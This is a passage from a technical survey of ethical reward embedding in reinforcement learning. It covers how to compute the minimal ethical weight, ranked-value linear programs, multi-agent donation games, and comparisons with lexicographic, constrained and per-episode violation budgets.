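The threshold w\* is the largest of these ratios over all states and all actions that lose ethical value, or 0 if the largest is negative. At any higher weight, each of these actions is strictly worse than following the policy, so every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. If w\* is positive, the action with the largest ratio ties with the policy when the weight equals w\*, so the agent could choose it, and at lower weights the agent prefers it. w\* is therefore the exact threshold for the guarantee that covers every state.

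The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Run ordinary value iteration on the ethical reward alone to find V_e\* and Q_e\*.
2. In each state, set aside the actions for which Q_e\* is lower than V_e\*.
3. Run value iteration on the individual reward, using only the remaining actions, to find the ethical-optimal policy and V_0\*.
4. For each action set aside, compute Q_0\* and the ratio, and take the largest ratio or 0.

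In the two-state model, the ethical-optimal policy moves from s0 to s1 and takes (4, 2) there. Its vectors are (1, 1) at s0 and (4, 2) at s1. That leaves three other actions to check.

| State | Other action | Values (Q_0\*, Q_e\*) | Individual gain | Ethical loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Stop at once | (3, −3) | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| s1 | Take (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| s1 | Take (4.5, 0.5) | (4.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |

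The largest ratio is 1, the same value the hull gave. The action worth (4.5, 0.5) misled the designer who ranked all the policies by ethical value and compared the top two. It doesn't change the result here because its ratio is not the largest.

The amount of computation no longer depends on the size of the hull. The designer needs two runs of value iteration, plus one division for each action set aside, which is at most 30 divisions with four actions and ten states. The hull also shows what the agent would do at lower weights, but if the designer only wants w\*, I see no reason to compute the hull first.

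Numerical error can affect the second step, which has to distinguish an action that loses no ethical value from one that loses very little, using the approximate values from value iteration. If the program treats a real loss of 0.0005 as a rounding error, it may accept an unethical policy as its reference. Treating a rounding error as a real loss makes it divide by a number close to zero, which can produce an enormous weight. The program can avoid both mistakes by waiting until the policy from value iteration stops changing, then solving the linear equations for that policy's values in exact fractions, provided that the model's numbers are exact.

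The formula can also give a larger weight than an agent with a fixed starting state needs. Suppose the agent in the two-state model can give up 10 of individual value at s0 to reach an extra state s2, where the threshold is 5. The formula then gives 5, but a weight just above 1 is enough for an agent that starts at s0, because it would never give up 10 to gain a discounted 2.5 from the harmful act in s2. The search over ties gives the exact threshold for a chosen start. Checking only the states that the ethical-optimal policy visits would not be safe, because one unethical action can lead the agent to a state where another becomes tempting.

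The same distinction affects the civility game, where Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the weight only for the starting state. Using the bin takes one extra step from there. If it takes two from another state, and the push into the bin is again the last step before the goal, the ratio for that state is 11.9/7 = 1.7 instead of 0.7.

The one-action formula appears in neither 2021 paper, but it is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer which rewards would make an agent's behaviour optimal. Barrett and Narayanan cite Ng and Russell's 2000 work on the subject when they suggest inferring an agent's weights from its actions. In the one-action formula, each rejected action rules out some weights, and w\* is the lower end of the range that remains.

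### A known, finite model

Every exact method here requires a complete model with finitely many states and actions. CHVI needs all the transition probabilities and rewards to update its sets, Li and colleagues' method needs them to evaluate neighbouring policies, and the one-action formula needs them for both runs of value iteration. A search over weights can use a learning algorithm instead, as Van Moffaert and colleagues do with Q-learning, but the values it compares and the resulting weight are then estimates.

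An error in the model can make the computed weight much too low. In the earlier example of a risky shortcut, if the designer put the probability of the penalty at 0.01 when it was really 0.001, the computed threshold would be 10. That is correct for the designer's model, but the agent would need a weight above 100 in the environment where it acts.

The number of states also limits the computation, even with a faster way to find the weight. The civility game has two agents and one piece of rubbish, each in one of eight possible cells, so it has at most 512 states. Each extra piece of rubbish multiplies this by eight. With ten pieces there are up to about 69 billion states, and even ordinary value iteration becomes impractical on most machines. Better software and hardware raise the limit somewhat. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking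 for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, run value iteration on graphics processors and report that their tool handles larger models and more objectives than two established programs, Storm and PRISM.

A designer with a complete model can also do without the weight. The one-action method finds the ethical-optimal policy before it finds w\*, and CHVI finds the same policy on the hull, so the designer could give that policy directly to the agent. The weight is useful when the agent has to learn for itself, for instance because someone else builds it and the designer controls only the rewards in its environment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have this case in mind when they write about designing ethical environments. This case requires a designer who knows the environment completely and an agent that starts out knowing nothing about it.

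## Experiments with several values, several agents and estimated weights

The Public Civility Game has one ethical value, one learning agent and a model small enough to solve exactly. Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors have since gone beyond each of these limits, but never all three at once. For several ranked values, they find the weights by linear programming. For several agents, they compute one weight per agent and use the largest. For games too big to solve exactly, they estimate the weight by repeatedly training agents at different weights.

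### Several weights at once

In their 2023 workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward and compare policies value by value, in order of rank. They treat the agent's own task as the value of achievement, which can rank anywhere except first.

The calculation again starts from the partial convex hull. The program sorts the hull's vectors by the ranking, and the first vector belongs to the ethical policy. The hull contains this policy whatever the ranking, so a designer who reorders the values can keep the hull and repeat only the later steps. This saves nearly all the computing time. In the largest synthetic case with a published breakdown, the hull took almost five hours to compute and the later steps took about a hundredth of a second.

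With one unknown weight, each rival policy gives a fraction, and the largest fraction is the threshold. With two or more unknown weights, each rival gives an inequality instead, and the weights have to satisfy all the inequalities together. Linear programming is the standard method for such problems. It makes one weighted sum as small as possible while obeying a list of linear conditions. Here the program is:

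```
minimise    w · V*
subject to  w · V* ≥ w · V + ε   for every other hull vector V
            every weight above 0
            weight on achievement = 1
```

V\* is the ethical policy's value vector at the starting state, w is the list of weights, and ε is the margin by which the ethical policy must score higher than any other policy.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the ranking using a one-state model with four actions. The table lists the rewards in order of rank, with the agent's own task as the value in last place.

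| Action | Top value | Second value | Own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| a2 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| a3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| a4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Actions a2 and a3 tie on the top value, and a3 scores higher on the second, so a3 is the ethical choice. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 make it optimal, and the researchers point out that 4, 3 and 1 also work. Far smaller weights work too. If u is the weight on the top value and v the weight on the second, a3 beats a1 when 9u > v + 1, beats a4 when 6u > v, and beats a2 at any positive weights. With u = 0.12 and v = 0.01, a3 scores 4.00 and the next best action, a1, scores 3.93.

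So the agent's own task can have the largest weight and still rank last in priority. The weights only have to make the agent reject the trades available in this model, and a1 gives up 9 units of the top value to gain 1 unit of each of the others. If someone added an action that gave up less of the top value for the same gain, the designer would have to solve the program again.

The example also shows a small technical flaw in the program. The sum to minimise, 8u + 4v + 3, keeps falling as v approaches zero, but v must stay above zero. No pair of weights therefore gives the smallest sum, and an implementation needs a positive lower bound, such as 0.01.

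### A car that values safety, comfort and achievement

The main example in the workshop paper is a car that crosses a grid of streets. In each step it moves zero, one or two cells up, left or right. Two pedestrians walk around and choose at random which crossing to take. The car receives a reward of 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area and 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian.

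With safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement third, the hull from the starting state has 14 policies, so the linear program must find weights that make the policy matching this ranking score higher than the other 13. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
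| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Best for achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −9.1 |

The numbers are consistent with undiscounted sums. The ethical car takes eight steps before it arrives, and the reckless one takes four. The reckless car drives over two bumpy areas and hits 0.75 pedestrians on average. In one sentence, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attach the −20 to safety instead of comfort. But the fractional average most likely belongs to the pedestrians, because they move at random while bumpy areas are fixed. The order of the vector also implies this.

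An agent trained with Q-learning on these weights settled at (6, 0, 0), as the theory predicts. It gave up 4 units of achievement and avoided every collision and bump.

The weights look wrong for a car that puts safety first. Driving over a bumpy area lowers its combined reward by 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, while hitting a pedestrian lowers it by only 10 × 0.55 = 5.5. If the car had to choose between one bump and one pedestrian, with everything else equal, it would hit the pedestrian. An optimal car that begins in the starting state never faces this choice, because it has a route that avoids both. The guarantee covers that car, but not one that has ended up in a worse position.

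The designer can reduce this risk by raising the safety weight. The ethical policy has a safety value of 0, so its score stays at 6 whatever the weight, while a higher weight lowers the score of every policy under which the car hits people. With a safety weight of 5, for example, the car loses 50 points for a collision.

The linear program doesn't find this improvement because the improvement doesn't change its objective. For the ethical policy, the sum to minimise is 6 + 0·w_c + 0·w_s, where w_c and w_s are the weights on comfort and safety. This is always 6, so every pair of weights that meets the conditions is equally good. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want small weights because they assume that providing rewards uses the designer's resources, and a penalty that nobody incurs uses none. On that view the program is correct, but the published weights need not be the smallest.

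Unavoidable penalties cause a worse problem. If even the safest route had an average safety value of −1, the sum would contain −w_s, which falls as the safety weight rises. Since no other route has a better safety value, raising the weight never breaks a condition, and the program would increase it without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid this and also make the objective meaningful for the car.

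Even then there may be no single smallest solution. To beat the reckless policy, the weights must satisfy 20w_c + 7.5w_s > 4. A comfort weight of 0.21 with almost no weight on safety is enough, and so is a safety weight of 0.54 with almost no weight on comfort. Neither pair is smaller in both weights. The proof that suitable weights exist still applies to ranked values, but it doesn't guarantee a unique minimum.

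### What the order of the values changes

Because achievement cannot come first, the car's three values allow four rankings.

| Ranking | Behaviour that counts as ethical | Weights, with achievement at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, comfort, achievement | No collisions, no bumps, then the quickest route | Comfort 0.75, safety 0.55 |
| Comfort, safety, achievement | The same | The same weights work |
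| Safety, achievement, comfort | No collisions, then the quickest route, bumpy or not | Safety high enough, comfort low enough |
| Comfort, achievement, safety | No bumps, then the quickest route, even if it endangers pedestrians | Comfort high enough, safety low enough |

Only the weights in the first row are published. The rest of the table follows from the definition of an ethical policy and from the fact that the car can reach zero on both safety and comfort. Swapping the top two values changes nothing because the same policy is perfect on both, so the workshop example does not test a conflict between safety and comfort.

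If Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the same streets and rewards in their later article on value systems, the differences they found between orderings must come from achievement's rank in each ordering.

Moving achievement up the ranking can turn a lower limit on a weight into an upper limit. Suppose we add an invented route to the example, a safe one that crosses one bumpy area and saves two steps. Its vector is (8, −10, 0), so it scores 8 − 10w_c, and the smooth route scores 6. If comfort ranks above achievement, the car should take the smooth route, so w_c must be above 0.2. If achievement ranks above comfort, the car should take the bumpy route, so w_c must be below 0.2. A designer who moved achievement above comfort but kept the published comfort weight of 0.75 would wrongly get the smooth route. With a single ethical value, extra weight never made the optimal policy less ethical,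 but with ranked values, giving a lower-ranked value too much weight can produce the wrong policy, just as giving a higher-ranked value too little can.

### Two agents and a donation box

When several agents learn at the same time, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every agent puts the ethical reward first and then does as well as it can for itself.

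Their testbed is the ethical Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid and each needs ten to survive. When both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The ethical value is beneficence, which the agents practise through a donation box. An agent gains 1 for each apple it gathers, and loses 1 for each apple it donates and for each step below the survival threshold. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough.

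Once the researchers have the target policies, they hold one agent's policy fixed, so that agent becomes part of the environment, like the neighbour in the civility game, and the other faces an ordinary MOMDP. They compute the second agent's ethical weight with the single-agent procedure, then swap the roles. In the game where the box has room for five apples, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6. Both receive 2.6, because an agent's best policy stays the same at any weight above its own threshold.

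| Capacity of the box | Ethical weight |
|---|---|
| 1 apple | 2.2 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 |

A rough check supports the size of these weights. Donating reduces the agent's reward by 1 and adds 0.7 times the weight, so it breaks even at a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. All the computed weights are higher, presumably because donating also takes a step that the agent could have used to move towards another apple. The weight doesn't rise or fall steadily with the capacity of the box, so a designer could not guess the weight for five apples from the weights for one and fifteen.

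Taking the largest weight makes the target an equilibrium. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also claim that ethical conduct is then each agent's best policy whatever the other one does. This stronger claim requires that an agent need the strongest incentive when everyone else is already behaving ethically. The condition suits situations where a few helpers are enough, such as when any passer-by could rescue a child from a pond. They argue informally, from the payoffs in a single state, that the condition holds in the Gathering Game.

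To keep the game small, they also let the agents see only a simplified state. For instance, an agent with one apple looks the same as an agent with nine. This leaves 18,432 states instead of several million, but the learners face a slightly different problem from the full game in the theorem.

The agents learned independently by Q-learning for 60,000 episodes, and the researchers then ran 50 simulations for each size of box. Both agents survived in every simulation, even with the smallest box. Without ethical rewards, the less efficient agent died in 60% of the simulations. Larger boxes made the final distribution of apples more equal.

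### Estimating the weight by training

The exact method could handle at most two agents on a grid of three by four cells. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, calls this method the optimal embedding and contrasts it with an approximate embedding for larger games. The optimal embedding relies on algorithms such as value iteration and Q-learning, which can find exact solutions but don't scale. The approximate embedding uses deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policies and generalise to new states.

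The group presented a first version in Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and gives its main results in Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. The algorithm works as follows:

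1. Train the agents with a method that always puts the ethical reward before the individual one, and record the ethical return of the resulting reference policy.
2. Choose an interval of weights from 0 to some number that is surely large enough.
3. Train new agents on the single reward R_0 + w·R_e, with w at the midpoint of the interval.
4. If their total ethical return is within a tolerance τ of the reference, treat the weight as sufficient and keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise keep the upper half.
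5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval is short enough, and use its upper end.

For step 1, the researchers wrote a new algorithm, MALPPO, because no existing one ranked objectives for several agents. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep-learning method that changes a policy in small steps. For step 3, they used MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the agents act separately but share information during training.

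The approach was tested on a Gathering Game with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which each agent has only a partial view. An efficient agent picks up an apple on 85% of its attempts and an inefficient one on 15%. Each agent needs 40 apples within 500 steps, and the box holds 15. Two agents are efficient in one version of the game and four in the other.

The search started with weights from 0 to 10, a tolerance of 4 and a target width of 0.2. It ended with the intervals 2.34 to 2.5 and 1.56 to 1.72. These end points determine the path of each search:

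| Test | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 works | 5 works |
| 2 | 2.5 works | 2.5 works |
| 3 | 1.25 fails | 1.25 fails |
| 4 | 1.875 fails | 1.875 works |
| 5 | 2.188 fails | 1.563 fails |
| 6 | 2.344 fails | 1.719 works |

Both searches rejected 1.25, which is below the break-even weight of 1.43 for a donation. The chosen weights were 2.5 and 1.71875.

Each game took seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report an average of 70 million steps per run and a total of 420 million, which covers only six runs, so the total seems to leave out the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau plans to shorten the search with Optimistic Linear Support.

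### Survival and returns at the estimated weights

To test the finished environments, the researchers trained new agents with another version of PPO, in which each agent learns independently. Testing with a different algorithm matters because the designer of an ethical environment doesn't know which algorithm other people will use there. The table gives the share of episodes in which all five agents survived. Each return is the sum of the five agents' published averages.

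| Game | Policies | All survive | Total ethical return | Total individual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two efficient agents | Reference | 100% | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| Two efficient agents | Trained at 2.5 | 100% | 37.8 | 24.0 |
| Four efficient agents | Reference | 99% | 29.1 | 67.2 |
| Four efficient agents | Trained at 1.71875 | 98% | 29.3 | 60.4 |

When trained without the ethical reward, all agents survived in only 10% of episodes with two efficient agents and 66% with four. The estimated weights therefore made a large difference, even with a learning algorithm that was not used in the search for them.

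On average, the efficient agents earned higher returns under the new policies than under the reference, but the totals fell in both games because the inefficient agents did worse. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' remark that the new policies achieve better individual returns therefore holds only for the efficient agents. In the game with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent's return dropped from −7.9 to −18.1. The researchers explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather more apples, which left fewer for the others. The weakest agent still nearly always survived, but the reward defines beneficence as donating apples, and the agents could do that well while making their neighbour's life harder.

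### A tolerance in place of a proof

The exact procedure guarantees that the ethical policy beats every other policy at the computed weight, while the approximate one shows only that agents trained at the estimated weight came close to a reference policy, which was itself imperfectly trained.

A tolerance of 4 is about 10% of the reference's total ethical return in one game and 14% in the other, so a set of policies can pass even if it falls noticeably short of the reference. The test also compares totals, so one agent's good conduct can make up for another's lapse. Because the test measures distance in both directions, it would also reject a weight if the agents beat the reference by more than 4. Accepting every total above the reference minus 4 would fix this last problem.

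Halving the interval relies on there being a single threshold. The single-agent theorem guarantees one, but Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have to assume one for their games. Their definition of an ethical environment is also weaker than the original, since it requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical. The agents could settle into an equilibrium that is not ethical, whereas the single-agent guarantee covers every optimal policy.

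Because the search trains the agents only once at each weight, it can also go wrong by chance. If the agents fail to learn the ethical policy at a weight that is high enough, the search moves up and ends with a weight that is larger than necessary but still sufficient. If they pass at a weight that is too low, the search moves down, and every later candidate is too low as well. In the game with two efficient agents, the final weight of 2.5 passed in the search's second test, and the search never returned to it. The later training run at 2.5 is therefore valuable as a repeat check. The 2,000 episodes behind the published averages are less helpful because they show how the trained agents behave, not how often training succeeds.

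The searches also provide some evidence on whether finding a small weight is worth the effort. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that at weights of 5 and above, the individual return fell while the ethical return hardly improved. They conclude that an excessive weight makes it harder for the agents to learn their own task. In the exact theory, all weights above the threshold have the same optimal policies, so such a loss would have to come from the learning process or from a change of equilibrium.

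Another possible explanation is that, with a tolerance of 4, a weight can pass the test while still lying below the exact threshold. Raising the weight from 2.5 to 5 would then gain the last bit of ethical return but lose a lot of individual return, as a move along the convex hull does. The agents at 5 would be learning correctly, and the agents at 2.5 would be slightly less ethical than the original definition requires. The published results fit both explanations.

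The small Gathering Game could help decide between them, because its exact weight is known. Mayoral-Macau reports that the approximate embedding achieved the same result there as the optimal one, but gives no figures. If the estimated weight for the box with five places were well below 2.6, the tolerance would be the likely cause.

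## Comparisons with other ways of giving ethics priority

In a weighted sum, a gain in individual reward can offset a loss in ethical reward, and the computed weight is large enough to give the ethical reward priority. Other researchers avoid this trade-off, for instance by ranking the rewards or by capping the violations an agent may commit.

### Ethics first, the task as a tie-breaker

In lexicographic selection, the agent keeps the actions with the highest ethical value in each state and, among these, takes the one with the highest individual value. In the rubbish table, only the bin reaches an ethical value of 2, so the agent uses the bin. The designer doesn't need to set a weight. The definition of an ethical-optimal policy uses the same order, so if the values are exact and an ethical policy exists, this rule and a weight above the threshold lead to equally good behaviour.

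But the rule needs a different learner, which keeps two estimates per action instead of one and compares them in order. It also depends on exact ties. Suppose two routes to the bin are equally ethical, but learning errors leave their estimated ethical values at 2.400 and 2.399. The agent takes the first route even if it is far slower, because any ethical difference outranks any individual one. At a weight of 0.71, the same error adds only 0.0007 to the first route's score, so a weighted agent takes the faster route. The designer can make a lexicographic agent ignore ethical differences below a threshold, but must then choose that threshold.

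The order can also apply within the ethical reward. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Stojanovski and others that avoids harm first and maximises good second. If breaking a norm counts as harm, an agent using this method would obey the norm in the earlier rescue example, where a shared weight led the agent to trespass.

Neufeld compared lexicographic selection with a weighted sum in a small version of Pac-Man, with a five-by-three grid and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gets 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. Eating a power pellet turns the ghost blue, and Pac-Man can then eat it for another 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent and count eating a blue ghost as eating a person, which is not benevolent, so eating the ghost brings a penalty of 1.

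For the weighted agent, Neufeld relies on Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' proof that a large enough weight exists, but does not report a hull computation or the weight used. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Some of these tests included a supervisor, a program that blocks forbidden actions just before the agent takes them.

| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
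|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Lexicographic | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Lexicographic | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted and lexicographic agents learned the same policy, as the theory predicts, but it was not ethical. With the supervisor, they ate one ghost in 1,000 games and scored no worse, so they could have avoided nearly all of the 142 ghosts they ate without it. A larger weight would probably not have helped, since the lexicographic agent made the same mistakes even though it puts ethics first without any weight. The more likely cause is incomplete learning.

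The supervisor worked badly with the agent that had learned only the task. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at a gate because the rule against crossing private land wasn't included when its route was planned. With the rule included, the car would have taken another road. An agent that learns from a combined reward can plan ahead for such rules.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agents had to estimate values from a few features of the game instead of storing a value for every state. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. The lexicographic agent stayed in its starting position, where it could not break a norm.

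The weighted-sum agent was more useful because it didn't give ethics strict priority. Its policy was not ethical by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition, since Pac-Man can avoid eating ghosts altogether by standing still. If he can also win without any risk of eating one, neither agent learned the ethical-optimal policy. Otherwise, standing still is the best an ethical agent can do, and an agent with an ethical weight above the threshold would learn to do the same.

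### A cap on violations

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected individual reward while keeping the expected cost, such as the number of violations per episode, at or below a limit d. The designer has to choose d, but a limit of "at most one collision in a thousand trips" is easier to explain to an owner or a regulator than an ethical weight of 0.71.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, train such an agent with a Lagrangian method. They subtract λ from the task reward for every violation. After each policy update, they raise λ if the average number of violations exceeds the budget and lower it if the average is below. So λ is an ethical weight that the method adjusts during training, without a model of the environment. But the learning algorithm has to measure violations separately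 and keep changing the reward, and the agent may exceed the budget until λ settles.

The constrained problem has the same solution as the embedding problem when its budget is the strictest that any policy can meet. In the rubbish table, requiring an ethical value of at least 2 selects the bin. If the requirement is only at least 1, the best solution is to use the bin on half the runs and to wait and throw on the other half, which gives average values of (8, 1). No weight makes this mixture the only optimal solution, because it can at best tie with the two policies it combines.

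A budget can also be impossible to meet. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning, and the robot may have to push another person off the bridge to get there in time. If the budgets for pushing and drowning are both zero, every action may be forbidden. Kolker and colleagues raise the same problem for a planner that maximises reward subject to a moral principle. A weighted sum always has an optimal policy, although here that policy does some harm.

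In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object that constraints are brittle in situations the rule-writers did not foresee and that combined rewards are too sensitive to scale. The first objection also applies to the ethical reward, because someone has to write that in advance too.

### Bad episodes and good averages

The expected number of violations doesn't show how they are spread across episodes. Suppose one policy kills one animal in every episode, and another kills ten animals in one episode out of ten. Both average one killing per episode. If they also earn the same individual reward, neither a weighted sum nor a constraint on the average can distinguish them.

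Singh and colleagues argue that harm in one episode is not undone by good conduct in another. They therefore score each episode before taking the average:

u = g(v)·R − c·v, with g(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v)))

R is the episode's task reward, v its number of violations and k the number allowed. The factor g is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it, so an episode that exceeds the budget earns almost nothing for the task. The charge c is 1 per violation when the budget is one or more, and 10 when it is zero. If R is 30 in every episode and each violation carries an ethical reward of −10, the two policies score as follows:

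| Policy | Weighted sum | Budget of one | Budget of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One killing in every episode | 30 − 10w | 28.9 | −9.9 |
| Ten killings in one episode out of ten | 30 − 10w | 26.0 | 16.9 |

The per-episode score distinguishes the policies, but which one ranks higher depends on the budget. With a budget of one, the first policy always complies. With a budget of zero, it never does, while the second complies in nine episodes out of ten. A stricter budget therefore won't necessarily prevent rare disasters.

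To train an agent on this score, Singh and colleagues reward each step with the change in u since the previous step, so the rewards add up to the score of the whole episode. The agent also sees its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the budget it has used.

Their experiments use Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and fights monsters. They set three dilemmas, each with an ethical reward of −10 for a violation:

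- No Killing forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability allows eight units of wood per episode and counts every further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

The study compares the per-episode method with a Lagrangian constraint, linear weights from 0.1 to 10, and plain penalties. In some of the plain-penalty runs, the episode ends after the first or fourth violation. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the researchers repeated each setting with three random seeds. Without ethical rewards, the agent killed a harmless creature in 95% of its No Killing episodes and earned a return of 37.1.

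On a graph of average return against average violations, all four methods lie on the same curve. Singh and colleagues expected this, because linear weights can reach only policies on the convex hull, and the best attainable averages all lie on its edge, so a per-episode method can't improve on them. The methods differ in how the violations are distributed. The table shows the No Killing agents that the researchers matched by average return.

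| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint, average of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last row is a poor test of weighted sums. Its agent has a higher return and nearly twice as many violations per step as the other two, so we should expect it to have more bad episodes. The higher return comes with the extra killings, though Singh and colleagues cite it as a reason the comparison is generous to the weighted sum. They also estimate that a killing adds about 2.5 points of return, while a weight of 0.1 subtracts only 1. On that estimate, the weight would have to exceed about 0.25 to outweigh the gain from killing, so an ethical embedding would never use 0.1 here.

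The constrained agent is a fairer comparison because its return and violation rate are close to those of the per-episode agent. The per-episode agent still does better, slightly in No Killing and by a large margin in Sustainability. In Sustainability, it exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the constrained agent, although one training run in that dilemma collapsed. A linear agent that also saw its running totals did not show the same improvement, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. Proportional Force is of little use for this comparison because even the unconstrained agent hardly ever struck from a distance.

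### When the two criteria agree

None of this affects an ethical-optimal policy that breaks no norms. The normative reward is never positive, so a good episode can't offset a bad one, and if the expected penalty is zero, the penalty is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. A policy with ten killings in one episode out of ten has an expected penalty below zero, and a weight above the threshold rules it out whenever a policy without killings exists. The average and per-episode views can therefore differ about violations only if some violation is unavoidable or the designer tolerates some.

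The strictest agents in Craftax fit this argument. In No Killing, the per-episode agent with a budget of zero earned 30.9, and the agents with the largest linear weights earned 30.9 to 31.0. All of these agents had almost no violations.

The per-episode score can even be the more permissive of the two. Suppose an agent can earn 30 safely, or 31 by a shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation. With a budget of zero, the safe route scores 29.9 and the shortcut 30.9, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the penalty for a violation is 10, this is the earlier shortcut example, where the threshold is 100, and an optimal agent with an ethical weight above 100 would take the safe route.

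When harm is unavoidable, different ethical criteria can favour different actions. Kolker and colleagues use the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, each of them has a 25% chance of dying, which includes a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected ethical value of −8.4 and stealing −5, so an agent that maximises expected ethical value steals. A designer whose first concern was to prevent a double death would have Hal wait. Raising the ethical weight can't settle this disagreement, because the weight multiplies both ethical values by the same number.

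### A robot that follows reasons

Dargasz ran the embedding procedure on the bridge scenario and compared it with an agent that follows explicit reasons. The reason-based agent learns rules from a moral judge, here a program that corrects its conduct. It learns to treat a person in the water as a reason to attempt a rescue and a person on the bridge as a reason not to push. The judge also teaches it to put rescue first. Separate neural networks handle delivery, rescue and collision avoidance.

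The embedded agent got a reward of 1 for a delivery, 1 for a rescue and −1 for pushing someone into the water. The computed weight was 0.53 for the starting state and 3.56 for all states. The larger weight comes from a state where the robot is about to deliver its parcel and has to turn back to save someone. Dargasz trained the agent with a weight of 3.45 and did not explain why this is slightly below 3.56. It is still far above the threshold of 0.53 for the starting state.

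| Result over 1,000 episodes | Embedded agent | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pushes | 0 | 44 |
| Episodes in which someone fell in | 874 | 631 |
| Rescues | 874 | 631 |

The embedded agent had learned that it could let the person on the bridge pass and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where a walker would fall in, and went there to wait. The other agent often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in, so the embedded agent's higher number of rescues does not show that it behaved better.

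Dargasz considers this overfitting, since a robot in a real town can't know where the next accident will happen or how long a swimmer will last. The objection is fair for an agent trained in one small simulation and then used elsewhere, but the procedure was only meant to guarantee optimal behaviour in the model it was given. Ignoring probabilities also has a drawback. In a version where a collision pushes the other person into the water half the time and a swimmer drowns with a probability of 10% per step, the reason-based agent started from the dilemma 1,000 times. It made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people. If one step of waiting had cleared the bridge, waiting would have meant roughly 76 fewer rescues and prevented all those pushes.

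The objection based on the experiments with changed surroundings is harder to answer. Moving the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge raised the computed weight from 1.95 to 2.2, and the embedded agent trained for the old spot rescued people in only 61 of the 791 episodes where someone fell in. A new agent trained at the new weight succeeded in all 817 such episodes. The reason-based agent also failed at first, but needed only a new rescue network. A designer who expects such changes has a reason to choose more than the smallest weight that works, since starting at 2.5 would have avoided the second calculation, though not the retraining.

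On a larger nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the weight calculation exceeded its two-hour limit. This is a problem with computing the hull rather than with using a weight, since the one-action formula doesn't need a hull. Dargasz also claims, mistakenly, that the procedure can't handle random outcomes because it needs a single next state for each action. Convex hull value iteration handles several possible next states by adding their hulls.

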